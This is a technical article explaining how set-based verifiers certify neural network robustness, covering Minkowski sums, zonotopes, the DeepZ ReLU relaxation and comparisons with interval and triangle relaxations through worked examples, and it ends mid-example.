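# Certifying neural network robustness with Minkowski sums, zonotopes and polytopes, and how far it scales

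## Robustness as a question about sets, and the Minkowski sum

Robustness certification is the part of formal verification that tries to prove that no change to a given input, such as a photograph, within a stated limit can alter a trained neural network's answer. The field exists because a network can be accurate on ordinary inputs and still misclassify slightly changed versions of them. A small change that causes such an error is an adversarial perturbation, and the altered input is an adversarial example. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) mentions that a driverless car can miss a slightly vandalized stop sign, and raises the worry that a minor change to a piece of malware could get it past a neural detector.

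Testing can find adversarial examples but can't rule them out. *AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an image of a handwritten 8 with 84 nearly white pixels. Brightening those pixels further can produce more than 10^1154 different images at 64-bit precision. Set-based verifiers treat all these images as a single geometric object, pass it through the network one layer at a time, and check the resulting set of outputs.

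### Local robustness

The standard case is the ReLU network. Each layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to every entry of the result. Each entry is one neuron. The last layer usually omits the ReLU and produces one score per class, and the predicted class is the one with the highest score. Convolutional layers, which slide a small filter across an image, fit the same description. Gehr and colleagues write out the equivalent matrix, which repeats the filter's weights from row to row. So the network alternates between affine maps (multiply by a matrix, add a vector) and ReLUs.

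Write f for the network, x for the input and y for its correct class. The perturbation set P contains every change δ that the adversary may make. The network is locally robust at x if f(x + δ) has its highest score at y for every δ in P. In terms of sets, let {x} ⊕ P stand for x plus each allowed change, and let C_y be the region of score vectors whose largest entry is entry y. Local robustness then reads:

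f({x} ⊕ P) ⊆ C_y

The region C_y is easy to handle because it is defined by one linear inequality for each rival class j, which requires score y to exceed score j. The input set is usually simple too. The image f({x} ⊕ P) is harder to handle because every ReLU can fold the set along a plane, and after a few layers the exact image may consist of an enormous number of flat-sided pieces.

A proof of this containment covers only one input and one perturbation set. A network that passes at ε = 0.01 for one photograph may fail for the next, or for the same photograph slightly rotated. Choosing P well is a separate problem, and Albarghouthi agrees with those in the verification community who think specification is harder than verification.

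A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every query it accepts with either a proof or a counterexample (here, an allowed perturbation that changes the class). Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in 2017, is both. They also showed that the verification problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which applies a zonotope-based verifier to language models, gives this as the reason verifiers for large networks are usually sound but incomplete.

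An incomplete set-based verifier replaces the exact image with an enclosure Y, a simpler set guaranteed to contain it. If Y lies inside C_y, the network is robust at x. If part of Y lies outside C_y, the result is inconclusive, because the points outside may be real outputs of the network or points added by the enclosure. A loose enclosure therefore can't produce a false certificate, but it can keep the verifier from certifying a network that is robust.

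### The Minkowski sum

The symbol ⊕ denotes the Minkowski sum. For two sets A and B of vectors,

A ⊕ B = {a + b : a in A, b in B}.

The Minkowski sum of A and B is the set of all points that a copy of B covers as it slides so that its origin visits every point of A.

Let A be the square [-1, 1]² and B the segment from (-1, -1) to (1, 1). Every vertex of their Minkowski sum is a corner of A plus an endpoint of B, which gives eight candidates. Adding (1, 1) to the four corners gives (2, 2), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 0). Adding (-1, -1) gives (-2, -2), (-2, 0), (0, -2) and (0, 0). The origin lies in the interior, so the sum is a hexagon with vertices ±(2, 2), ±(2, 0) and ±(0, 2). Its area is 12. The smallest axis-aligned box around it, [-2, 2]², has area 16 because it also contains two triangles outside the sum, at the corners (2, -2) and (-2, 2).

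Set propagation rests on two facts about this operation. One concerns matrices:

W(A ⊕ B) = WA ⊕ WB

This follows from applying W(a + b) = Wa + Wb to every pair of points. A verifier can therefore apply a weight matrix to a complicated set by applying it to each of the set's simple summands and adding the results.

The other concerns how far a set reaches in a given direction. The support function of A in direction w, written h_A(w), is the largest value of w·a over all points a in A. Since nothing ties the choice of a to the choice of b, the largest value of w·(a + b) is the sum of the two separate maxima:

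h_{A ⊕ B}(w) = h_A(w) + h_B(w)

In the hexagon example, take w = (1, -1). The square reaches 2 in that direction and the segment reaches 0, so the hexagon reaches 2, while the enclosing box reaches 4. Support functions are also easy to compute after applying a matrix, because h_{WA}(w) = h_A(Wᵀw), where Wᵀ is the transpose of W. *Real Gaussian exponential sums via a real moment map* (2024) restates the known result that two convex bodies with the same support function are the same body. Support functions also save computation. When only a few directions matter, one can add the sets' support values in those directions without building the summed set. *Scalable Reachability Analysis of Linear Continuous Systems with Property-Driven Time-Step Adaptation* (2026) relies on this saving.

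Because ⊕ pairs every a with every b, the sum is too big when the two quantities vary together. Albarghouthi illustrates this with a toy network that computes x + (-x). Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1, adding the intervals [0, 1] and [-1, 0] gives [-1, 1]. A useful representation therefore has to keep some record of which quantities vary together.

### Zonotopes

A zonotope is a centre plus a Minkowski sum of finitely many line segments:

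Z = {c + Gβ : every entry of β in [-1, 1]}

Each column g of the matrix G is a generator and contributes the segment from -g to g. Each entry of β is a noise symbol. The hexagon above is the zonotope with centre 0 and generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes zonotopes as projections of a higher-dimensional cube. This description is equivalent because β ranges over a cube with one dimension per generator, and G projects that cube into the space of interest. For the hexagon, the cube is three-dimensional.

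A box around a 784-pixel image has 2^784 corners, but its zonotope representation needs only one centre c and a matrix G of 784 generators. The affine map Wx + b sends the centre to Wc + b and the generator matrix to WG, with no approximation error. Adding the centres of two zonotopes and placing their generator matrices side by side gives their Minkowski sum.

Exact bounds in any direction w follow in a couple of lines. For a point of Z,

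w·z = w·c + β₁(w·g₁) + … + β_p(w·g_p).

Each noise symbol appears in one term only, and no constraint links one symbol to another. To make the expression as large as possible, set β_i to 1 where w·g_i is positive and to -1 where it is negative. Every term then contributes |w·g_i|. Reversing all the signs gives the minimum. So w·z ranges exactly over

w·c ± Σ |w·g_i|.

That is one pass over the generator matrix. For a general polytope, the same bound requires solving a linear program.

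This formula is also how a verifier checks the final containment in C_y. Suppose, following an example of Albarghouthi's, that the output zonotope for a two-class network is (2 + β₁, 4 + β₁ + β₂), and the correct class is class 2. The first score lies in [1, 3] and the second in [2, 6]. These intervals overlap, so they don't prove that class 2 always scores higher. But both scores contain β₁, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. Score 2 minus score 1 is 2 + β₂, which lies in [1, 3], so class 2 always wins and the network is robust. With ten classes, the verifier checks that nine such minima are positive, one for each incorrect class. *From Points to Sets* (2026) uses the same exact minimum for safety checks in a network's latent space, the internal representation on which later layers operate.

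The bounds are exact for the zonotope but not necessarily for the network. An affine layer maps a zonotope to another zonotope, but a ReLU generally does not, so the verifier has to replace the ReLU's output set with a zonotope that contains it.

### Which perturbation sets are zonotopes

The most common perturbation set P lets each pixel change by at most ε, independently of the others. This is the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, the box [-ε, ε]^n, which is the Minkowski sum of n segments, each running from -ε to ε along one pixel's axis. The set {x} ⊕ P is therefore a zonotope with centre x and generator matrix ε times the identity.

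Brightening works the same way. Gehr and colleagues allow every pixel above 1 - δ to rise independently to any value up to 1. For the three-pixel image (0.6, 0.85, 0.9) and δ = 0.2, the first pixel stays at 0.6 and the others range over [0.85, 1] and [0.9, 1]. These ranges form a zonotope with centre (0.6, 0.925, 0.95) and generators (0, 0.075, 0) and (0, 0, 0.05). They also consider changes along a single line, in the direction a well-known attack would push the image, which require only one generator.

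The ℓ2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels can change a lot or many can change a little. The ball is round and a zonotope has finitely many flat faces, so no zonotope equals it, but zonotopes can approximate it arbitrarily closely. In the plane, m segments of equal length in evenly spaced directions add up to a regular polygon with 2m sides. When this polygon is fitted around a disc, its corners stick out by 41% of the radius with two segments, 8% with four and 2% with eight. Adding a segment always allows a tighter fit, so there is no tightest zonotope around the disc, as Albarghouthi points out. Shapes that zonotopes can approximate arbitrarily closely are called zonoids, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Zonohedron* describes as limiting cases.

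The ℓ1 ball limits the total change, added up over all pixels. In two dimensions it is a square standing on its corner, which is a zonotope with generators (ε/2, ε/2) and (ε/2, -ε/2). In three dimensions it is an octahedron, which is not a zonotope because its triangular faces have no centre of symmetry, and every face of a zonotope has one. On the face of a zonotope that lies furthest in some direction w, every noise symbol with w·g_i ≠ 0 is fixed at 1 or -1, and the others remain free. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes how the contribution of fixed noise symbols moves into the centre, leaving a smaller zonotope. Each face is therefore itself a zonotope, and so has a centre of symmetry. The ℓ1 ball still has triangular faces in higher dimensions, so it is not a zonotope there either.

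Adding more segments doesn't let zonotopes approximate the ℓ1 ball arbitrarily well either. Witsenhausen (1973) showed in *Metric inequalities and the zonoid problem* that the three-dimensional ℓp ball is not a zonoid, or limit of zonotopes, when p is below log 3 / log 2 (about 1.58), which includes the octahedron at p = 1. According to *On zonoids whose polars are zonoids*, the zonoids form a closed and nowhere dense set in three or more dimensions, so near any symmetric convex shape there are others that zonotopes cannot approximate arbitrarily well.

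For such perturbation sets, the verifier first encloses P in a zonotope, typically a box, and certifies robustness against the zonotope instead. This is sound because robustness against a set implies robustness against any set it contains. How much precision the enclosure loses depends on the direction. The table compares how far the three balls of radius ε reach.

| Limit on the change | Reach in direction w | Reach when w is 784 ones | Zonotope? |
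|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞: each pixel at most ε | ε times the sum of the \|w_i\| | 784ε | Yes |
| ℓ2: Euclidean length at most ε | ε times the Euclidean length of w | 28ε | Only as a limit |
| ℓ1: total change at most ε | ε times the largest \|w_i\| | ε | Not in three or more dimensions |

All three balls reach ε along a single pixel's axis, so enclosing them in a box doesn't widen that pixel's range. But for a neuron that adds up all 784 pixels with equal weight, boxing an ℓ1 ball makes the range of possible inputs 784 times wider. A tighter enclosure can reduce this gap, but for the ℓ1 ball some gap always remains.

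### Combining separate sources of error

Real inputs often contain errors from more than one source. If P₁ and P₂ are the sets of possible errors from two sources, and any error in P₁ can occur together with any error in P₂, the full perturbation set is the Minkowski sum P₁ ⊕ P₂.

Suppose a camera's exposure drifts, so that all pixels rise or fall together by up to 0.05 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The camera then rounds each pixel to one of 256 levels, which adds a separate error of at most 1/510, or about 0.002, to each pixel. The drift is one generator with 0.05 in every entry. The rounding error is a small box with one generator of length 1/510 per pixel. Combining the two lists of generators gives the Minkowski sum, a zonotope with n + 1 generators for n pixels.

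Now look at the difference between two neighbouring pixels, the kind of quantity an edge-detecting filter computes. The drift cancels, and only the two rounding errors remain, so the difference moves by at most about 0.004. A plain box would give each pixel its own independent error of 0.052 and let the difference move by 0.104, some 26 times as much. (Strictly speaking, rounding error depends on the value being rounded, so the two sources are not quite independent. The Minkowski sum then contains some combinations that never happen, which makes it an enclosure and still sound.)

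The same technique covers errors that arise inside the computation. In *The Zonotope Abstract Domain Taylor1+*, Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot store a zonotope's coefficients as floating-point numbers, so every addition may introduce a small rounding error. They bound these errors, rounding upwards, and make the total the coefficient of a new noise symbol. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) treat networks that compute in low-precision integers. Rounding to the nearest integer changes a value by at most ½, so where the value isn't clamped, they add a generator of size ½ for that neuron.

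Albarghouthi cites work by Jia and Rinard showing that a network proved robust over the real numbers may not be robust on a machine that computes in finite precision.

### Abstract interpretation, and where the method came from

Abstract interpretation is the general framework behind these methods. Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced it in 1977 to prove facts about computer programs without running them on every input. One first picks an abstract domain, which is a family of shapes that a computer can store, such as boxes, zonotopes or general polyhedra. For each operation in the program, one then writes an abstract transformer, a rule that takes a shape and returns another containing every result the operation could produce from points in the first. This containment property is called soundness. A chain of sound transformers is also sound, so one can analyze a long program step by step.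 Neural networks suit this approach because even a huge one consists of a few kinds of operation and has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the data.

A small example from Gehr and colleagues shows why the choice of shape matters. Four input points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), go through a linear map whose first output is 2x₁ - x₂, and the claim is that this output never falls below -2. The claim is true, since the four values are -1, 1, -1 and 2. The tightest box around the points, [0, 2] × [1, 3], allows outputs down to -3, so the box domain fails to prove it. A zonotope with centre (1, 2) and generators (½, ½), (½, 0) and (0, ½) also contains the four points. The directional formula gives 0 ± (½ + 1 + ½), or [-2, 2], which is just tight enough to prove the claim. A general polyhedron gives a minimum of -1 but takes much more computation.

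Albarghouthi traces the zonotope domain to Girard, who in 2005 used it to compute which states a physical system can reach. In a linear system with uncertain inputs, each time step applies a linear map to the current set of states, then takes the Minkowski sum of the result and the set of possible disturbances. Zonotopes are closed under both operations. Girard may not have been the first to use them this way, since Ghorbal and colleagues cite a 1998 paper by Kühn on zonotopes in numerical error control.

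Researchers in program analysis came to zonotopes by a different route, through affine arithmetic, which represents each program variable as a central value plus multiples of shared noise symbols. Ghorbal and colleagues (2009) observed that the joint range of all the variables is then a zonotope. One of their test cases was an eighth-order digital filter from industry, whose true output lies within [-0.20, 1.20]. Boxes and octagons (shapes that also bound sums and differences of pairs of variables) gave no finite bound, and the researchers stopped the analysis with general polyhedra after 24 hours. Zonotopes gave [-3.81, 4.81] in half a second, which is loose but finite. Zonotope methods have continued to offer middling precision for very little computation. Goubault and Putot (2009) report that an early version of the zonotope domain, extended to floating-point error, was already in use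 in FLUCTUAT, an industrial program analyser.

In 2018, Gehr and colleagues extended this approach to neural networks with their system AI2. Existing methods could handle the affine layers, so most of the design effort went into abstract transformers for the ReLU and max-pooling layers. Later that year, Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018). This verifier uses approximations designed specifically for ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, and its guarantees hold under floating-point arithmetic.

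## Passing a zonotope through the layers of a network

A set-based verifier starts from the zonotope {x} ⊕ P and encloses the outputs of each layer in turn. Affine layers add no error, so any looseness in the enclosure comes from the ReLUs.

A network with two hidden neurons is enough to show each step. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ each range over [-1, 1], and it computes

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ - x₂, y = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂).

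The true range of y is [0, 2]. When z₁ and z₂ are both positive, y is their sum, 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. Otherwise y is 0. The input (1, 0) gives y = 2, and (-1, 0) gives y = 0.

### Linear and convolutional layers

The input set of the example is a zonotope with x₁ = β₁ and x₂ = β₂. The affine rule from the previous section holds for each choice of noise symbols β separately:

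W(c + Gβ) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)β.

Since β is the same on both sides, each input point and its output point share the same noise symbols. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* expresses this in terms of slices: fixing some noise symbols at particular values in the new zonotope gives exactly the set of outputs for the slice of inputs with those values.

In the example, z₁ = β₁ + β₂ and z₂ = β₁ - β₂. Each ranges over [-2, 2], and together they fill a diamond of area 8 with corners (±2, 0) and (0, ±2). Interval arithmetic finds the same two ranges but keeps only those, so its set is the whole square [-2, 2]², with area 16. The square contains the point (2, 2), which would require x₁ = 2. If the next layer added z₁ and z₂, the zonotope would give 2β₁, whose range is correctly [-2, 2], while intervals would give [-4, 4].

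For a convolutional layer, the verifier can convolve the centre as if it were an ordinary image, then convolve each generator without adding the bias, so it doesn't have to build the equivalent matrix. Average pooling is affine too, and so is batch normalization once training has ended. With p generators, passing the zonotope through an affine layer takes about as much computation as running p + 1 ordinary inputs through it.

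### Residual connections and shared noise symbols

A residual connection adds a block's input x to its output F(x), giving x + F(x). Both terms depend on x, and a verifier can either keep track of this shared dependence or lose it.

Suppose x = c + Gβ, and the zonotope for F(x) is c' + G'β + Hγ, where γ holds noise symbols that arose inside the block. Adding the two expressions symbol by symbol gives

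(c + c') + (G + G')β + Hγ.

The plain Minkowski sum concatenates G and G' instead of adding them. This gives x and F(x) separate copies of β, as if the input could have one value in the block and another on the skip connection. For the x + (-x) network of the previous section, with x = β₁, adding matching generators gives exactly 0, while the Minkowski sum gives [-2, 2].

Matching generators gives a zonotope that always lies inside the Minkowski sum. The two sets have the same centre, and a matched pair of generators g and g' contributes |w·(g + g')| to the set's reach from the centre in a direction w, which is at most the |w·g| + |w·g'| from an unmatched pair. The two sets reach equally far in direction w when w·g and w·g' don't have opposite signs for any pair.

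Noise symbols must not be shared where the dependence isn't real, though. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* has a good example of getting this wrong in both directions. It compares two runs of the same network on two inputs x and x' that both lie in [0, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. If both inputs are 0.5 + 0.5β₁, their difference is always 0, and the analysis silently skips every pair of distinct inputs. This is unsound. Two unrelated noise symbols are sound but let the difference reach 1. The solution is to share most of the variation and leave a little separate:

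x = 0.5 + 0.45β₁ + 0.05β₂, x' = 0.5 + 0.45β₁ + 0.05β₃.

The difference is then 0.05β₂ - 0.05β₃, which ranges over [-0.1, 0.1]. These two expressions cover exactly the allowed pairs.

### Enclosing a ReLU

Before a ReLU layer, the verifier uses the formula from the previous section to compute bounds l and u on each neuron's input z from the zonotope. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and the neuron keeps its affine expression. If u ≤ 0, the output is 0. Both cases are exact. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is called unstable. The ReLU's graph then bends within the interval, so no zonotope can match it exactly.

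Singh and colleagues replace the kinked graph with a parallelogram. Two of its sides are vertical, at z = l and z = u. The other two are parallel lines with slope

λ = u/(u - l).

The lower line passes through the origin. The upper one is the chord of the graph, from (l, 0) to (u, u). The vertical distance between the lines is -λl, and DeepZ sets μ to half of that:

μ = -lu/(2(u - l)).

The neuron's output becomes λz + μ + μβ_new, where β_new is a noise symbol not yet used elsewhere. Here μ is both the shift of the centre and the size of the new generator.

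To prove that this is sound, it is enough to show that for every z in [l, u],

λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λz + 2μ.

The lower line λz never lies above ReLU(z). Since l is negative and u is positive, λ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so λz ≤ z = ReLU(z) when z ≥ 0, and λz < 0 = ReLU(z) when z < 0.

The upper line is λz + 2μ = λ(z - l). When z < 0, the ReLU is 0, and the line is at least 0 because z ≥ l. When z ≥ 0, the gap between the line and the ReLU is λ(z - l) - z. This gap shrinks as z grows, because λ < 1, and it reaches 0 at z = u, because λ(u - l) = u. So the gap is never negative for z between 0 and u.

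So ReLU(z) differs from λz + μ by some amount e of size at most μ, and setting β_new = e/μ recovers the true output exactly. This works for all the neurons in a layer at once. For any real input, the old noise symbols keep their values, each unstable neuron's new symbol is set to its own e/μ, and the resulting point of the new zonotope is the layer's true output. The proof works for any valid bounds l and u, even if they aren't the tightest possible, which matters because in deeper layers the bounds come from a set that is already too large.

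In the example, both neurons have l = -2 and u = 2, so λ = ½ and μ = ½. The verifier writes

ReLU(z₁) → ½(β₁ + β₂) + ½ + ½β₃
ReLU(z₂) → ½(β₁ - β₂) + ½ + ½β₄

and adds them:

y → 1 + β₁ + ½β₃ + ½β₄.

The symbol β₂ has cancelled. The range is 1 ± (1 + ½ + ½), or [-1, 3].

The two errors need separate noise symbols. If both neurons used β₃, the computed difference ReLU(z₁) - ReLU(z₂) would be β₂, with range [-1, 1]. But the input (1, 1) gives z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 0, so the true difference is 2. With separate symbols, the range is [-2, 2], which is exact in this example.

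Using separate symbols loses precision because related errors no longer cancel. Running the example network twice on the same input and subtracting the two outputs should give 0. The input symbols cancel, but the four error symbols remain, so the computed difference is [-2, 2]. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* avoids this by propagating a third zonotope for the difference itself, alongside the two for the separate runs.

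The benefit of sharing symbols varies in practice. Debbas and colleagues bound the difference between a network's output and that of its low-precision version, using either shared or independent input symbols. Over 150 tests on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the average width of the bound was 361.18 with sharing and 361.11 without. Sharing requires an additional enclosure for the rounding of the inputs, which probably offsets the benefit. In both versions, the ReLU and rounding errors inside the two networks also have separate symbols.

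To keep the analysis sound under floating-point arithmetic, Singh and colleagues store every coefficient, including λ and μ, as a small interval with its ends rounded outwards. They also add error terms because floating-point sums can vary slightly with the order in which numbers are added.

### Why this slope

Other slopes are sound too. For any slope λ between 0 and u/(u - l), the lower line can stay at λz while the upper one passes through (u, u). The area of the parallelogram is then (1 - λ)u(u - l), which falls as λ rises. For slopes from u/(u - l) up to 1, the upper line has to pass through (l, 0) instead, and the area is -λl(u - l), which rises with λ. The area is therefore smallest at λ = u/(u - l), which is why Singh and colleagues choose that slope.

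Area in this plane is a proxy for the real goal, tight bounds at the end of the network. Minimizing the volume of the whole output zonotope might be a better target, but Singh and colleagues judged that it would take too much computation, and it would not let them treat the neurons one at a time. For each neuron, their method takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols. AI2's original ReLU transformer relied on a computationally heavy operation for joining zonotopes, and Singh and colleagues describe it as slower and less precise than theirs.

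The example shows how little the area settles. Give both neurons the same slope λ between 0 and ½, and the range of y works out as

[-2λ, 4 - 2λ].

The interval for y has width 4 for any slope λ from 0 to ½. Raising λ over that range moves the interval from [0, 4] to [-1, 3], which improves the upper bound and worsens the lower one. Beyond ½ both bounds get worse, reaching [-2, 6] at λ = 1. So the best slope is 0 for bounding y from below and ½ for bounding it from above. More generally, Albarghouthi notes that a ReLU has a single best interval enclosure but infinitely many zonotope enclosures that can't be ranked against each other, and that it is hard to predict which will do well in practice.

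*On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepZ's parallelogram relaxation as equivalent to those in three other verifiers from 2018: CAP, Fast-Lin and Neurify.

### A whole layer as a Minkowski sum

Put the slopes of a layer's neurons on the diagonal of a matrix D, using 1 for neurons that are always active and 0 for those that are always off. Let B be the box whose side for neuron i is [0, 2μ_i], with μ_i = 0 for stable neurons. If Z is the zonotope entering the ReLU layer, the enclosure of its output is

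ReLU(Z) ⊆ DZ ⊕ B.

That is a linear image of the old zonotope plus a box of errors. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2024) gives the general rule that adding a box to a zonotope shifts the centre by the box's midpoint and appends one generator per side, half as long as that side. Here the new centre is Dc + μ and the new generator matrix is [DG, diag(μ)], where μ now stands for the vector of all the μ_i. The columns of diag(μ) for stable neurons are zero and can be dropped.

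Gehr and colleagues' four-point example, from the end of the previous section, shows a layer with both kinds of neuron. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) takes up the same example and follows its linear map with a ReLU. After the map, the two neurons hold

½β₁ + β₂ - ½β₃ and 2 + ½β₁ + ½β₃,

with ranges [-2, 2] and [1, 3]. The neuron with range [1, 3] is stable and passes through untouched. The other is unstable, with λ = ½ and μ = ½. Applying DeepZ to this layer turns the pair into

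½ + ¼β₁ + ½β₂ - ¼β₃ + ½β₄ and 2 + ½β₁ + ½β₃.

Both neurons still contain β₁ and β₃, so a later layer can still exploit the relationship between them.

Because a weight matrix distributes over a Minkowski sum, one can also write out the final set for a whole network. With two hidden layers it is a single point plus three sets:

W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁P ⊕ W₃D₂W₂B₁ ⊕ W₃B₂.

The leftmost set is the image of the perturbation set if every ReLU is replaced by a line of slope λ. The other two are the error boxes of the two hidden layers, each carried through the later layers. The sizes of the three sets are linked, because a larger P widens the bounds l and u, which enlarges the boxes. In the two-neuron example, the linear part is [-1, 1] and each neuron contributes an error of [0, 1], so the sum is [-1, 1] ⊕ [0, 1] ⊕ [0, 1] = [-1, 3].

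The enclosure is loose because the Minkowski sum lets the error ReLU(z) - λz take any value in [0, 2μ] regardless of z, even though z determines the error exactly.

### Four ranges for the same output

For the example network, the error can be written down exactly. Any ReLU satisfies ReLU(z) = ½z + ½|z|, so

y = x₁ + ½|x₁ + x₂| + ½|x₁ - x₂| = x₁ + M, where M is the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|.

The zonotope replaces M with a free quantity between 0 and 2, which makes both bounds on y too loose. M can't exceed 1, but the verifier bounds ½|z₁| and ½|z₂| separately, each by 1, even though no point in the diamond makes both that large. The upper bound on y therefore becomes 3 instead of 2. M is also never smaller than |x₁|, so x₁ = -1 forces M = 1 and y = 0. The zonotope allows x₁ = -1 together with M = 0, so the lower bound becomes -1 instead of 0.

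Interval arithmetic takes fewer steps. Each ReLU has an output in [0, 2], and the two ranges add up to [0, 4]. The lower bound is exact because a box can represent the constraint that a ReLU's output is never negative. The upper bound is loose because the intervals discard how the outputs depend on the inputs.

The triangle relaxation does better than both. For an unstable neuron with input z and output v, Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, uses three linear constraints:

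v ≥ 0, v ≥ z, v ≤ u(z - l)/(u - l).

They describe a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This is the smallest convex region that contains the ReLU's graph, and its area is exactly half that of the DeepZ parallelogram. Albarghouthi notes that it fits inside both the parallelogram and the interval box. A triangle isn't a zonotope, so the directional formula no longer applies and the verifier has to solve a linear program. In the example, the program has variables x₁, x₂, v₁ and v₂, and its objective is v₁ + v₂. The upper constraints add up to

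v₁ + v₂ ≤ ½z₁ + 1 + ½z₂ + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The point x = (1, 0) attains this bound. There z₁ = z₂ = 1, and each triangle allows an output of 1.5 where the real ReLU gives 1. Since v₁ and v₂ can't be negative, the minimum is 0 and the range is [0, 3].

| Method | Allowed outputs of a ReLU with input z in [-2, 2] | Range of y |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | max(0, z) | [0, 2] |
| Triangle, linear program | from max(0, z) to ½z + 1 | [0, 3] |
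| Zonotope (DeepZ) | from ½z to ½z + 1 | [-1, 3] |
| Intervals | from 0 to 2 | [0, 4] |

The triangle fixes the lower bound but leaves the upper bound at 3. As long as the verifier treats each neuron separately on the range [-2, 2], no other convex region would lower the upper bound, because every such region contains the triangle. Lowering it to 2 requires either constraints that involve both neurons or splitting the input set into cases.

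Ehlers also uses the linear program to improve the triangles. Interval arithmetic supplies the initial bounds on each neuron, and the program then minimizes and maximizes each neuron's value in turn. The new bounds give narrower triangles, and the process can be repeated. This takes far more computation than one pass over a generator matrix.

Zonotopes and intervals are incomparable, meaning that neither is always at least as tight as the other. Here, the zonotope can prove y < 3.5 and intervals cannot, while only intervals can prove y > -0.5. The zonotope's lower bound is looser because the parallelogram extends below the interval box on the left, down to λl, which gives an unstable neuron a computed range of [λl, u] instead of [0, u]. This happens even though every box is a zonotope and the parallelogram has a smaller area than the box (-l/(u - l) times the box's area, which is one half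 here).

Both ranges contain the true range, so a verifier can run both methods and keep the overlap. In the example this gives [0, 3], which happens to match the linear program. The overlap can also be wider than the linear program's range. For ReLU(x) - x with x in [-1, 1], which is a tiny residual block, the true range is [0, 1], and the triangle relaxation gives exactly that. The zonotope gives [-½, 1] and intervals give [-1, 2], so their overlap is [-½, 1], which is still too wide.

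CROWN and DeepPoly get part of the benefit of the triangle relaxation without solving a linear program. They keep the DeepZ upper line, but their lower line is either v = 0 or v = z, whichever gives the smaller area between the two lines. In the example, they would choose v = 0 and also get [0, 3]. The upper and lower lines are not parallel, so the result is not a zonotope.

In practice, intervals usually do much worse on networks that were not trained to suit them. Jovanović and colleagues can prove for only a few pairs of relaxations that one is always tighter than the other, so they also measured tightness. For a conventionally trained convolutional network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they plotted how the share of images each method could certify changed with the size of the perturbation. The area under the curve was 0.73 for intervals, 3.00 for DeepZ and 3.36 for CROWN.

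### Tanh, sigmoid and max pooling

The same method works for other activation functions f. We choose a slope λ, find the minimum and maximum of f(z) - λz on [l, u], and add a new noise symbol to cover that range. The layer's output is again DZ ⊕ B, with different entries in D and B.

For tanh and sigmoid, Singh and colleagues set λ to the smaller of the slopes at the two ends, f'(l) and f'(u). An S-shaped curve is never flatter between l and u than at the flatter of the two ends, so f(z) - λz can only increase from l to u. Its extremes are therefore at the ends too, and the new generator has size

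½(f(u) - f(l) - λ(u - l)).

*From Points to Sets* uses the slope of the chord from (l, f(l)) to (u, f(u)) instead. For tanh on [-2, 2], the endpoint rule has a slope of only 0.07 and an error of ±0.82, so it loses most of the connection between input and output. The chord has a slope of 0.48 and an error of ±0.28, but its strip allows outputs out to ±1.25, which tanh cannot produce, while the endpoint rule gives the exact range, ±0.96. Singh and colleagues require that exact range and minimize the area subject to it.

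The same trade-off arises for an unstable ReLU. The chord rule gives λ = u/(u - l), the slope DeepZ uses. Keeping the output range exact would require λ = 0, which gives the interval box.

Max pooling outputs the largest of a few neighbouring values. A verifier can build it from ReLUs, since

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b - a).

To bound the maximum of two values a and b, the analysis uses the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b - a). It subtracts the two affine expressions, applies the ReLU enclosure if the sign of the difference is uncertain, and adds a back, combining the coefficients of shared noise symbols. If a = 2β₁ and b = 2β₁ + 1, their ranges [-2, 2] and [-1, 3] overlap, but b - a is always 1, so the ReLU is stable and the maximum is exactly b. When the sign is uncertain, the output is (1 - λ)a + λb + μ + μβ_new, a weighted average of the two inputs plus an error term. A window of four values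 takes three such steps, and each can add a noise symbol.

Ehlers wanted to avoid this route because it needs many more ReLU neurons, and gives direct linear constraints for max pooling instead. The output d is at least as large as every input c_i. If input j is the maximum, all the others are at least at their lower bounds l_i, so the sum of the inputs is at least d plus the sum of those other lower bounds. The verifier doesn't know which input will be the maximum, so it leaves out the largest lower bound, which is always safe:

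Σ c_i ≥ d + Σ l_i - max l_i.

These constraints suit a linear program better than a zonotope. Softmax and attention multiply and divide uncertain quantities, so they need their own enclosures.

### Checking the output set

After the last layer, the verifier must check whether the zonotope of class scores lies entirely in C_y, the region where the correct class scores highest. As in the previous section, it subtracts each other class's score from the correct one and checks that the minimum of each difference is positive. Subtraction is affine, so the verifier can fold it into the last weight matrix so that the network outputs these margins directly. Folding doesn't change the result for zonotopes, whose shared symbols cancel either way, but it helps with intervals. For example, if the last hidden neuron h lies in [0, 2], the correct class scores h + 1 and another class scores h, the separate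 ranges [1, 3] and [0, 2] overlap, but the folded layer computes a margin of exactly 1.

Albarghouthi calls this check one-sided because failing it doesn't disprove robustness. In the running example, let y be the score of a rival class and t the constant score of the correct class, so the margin is t - y.

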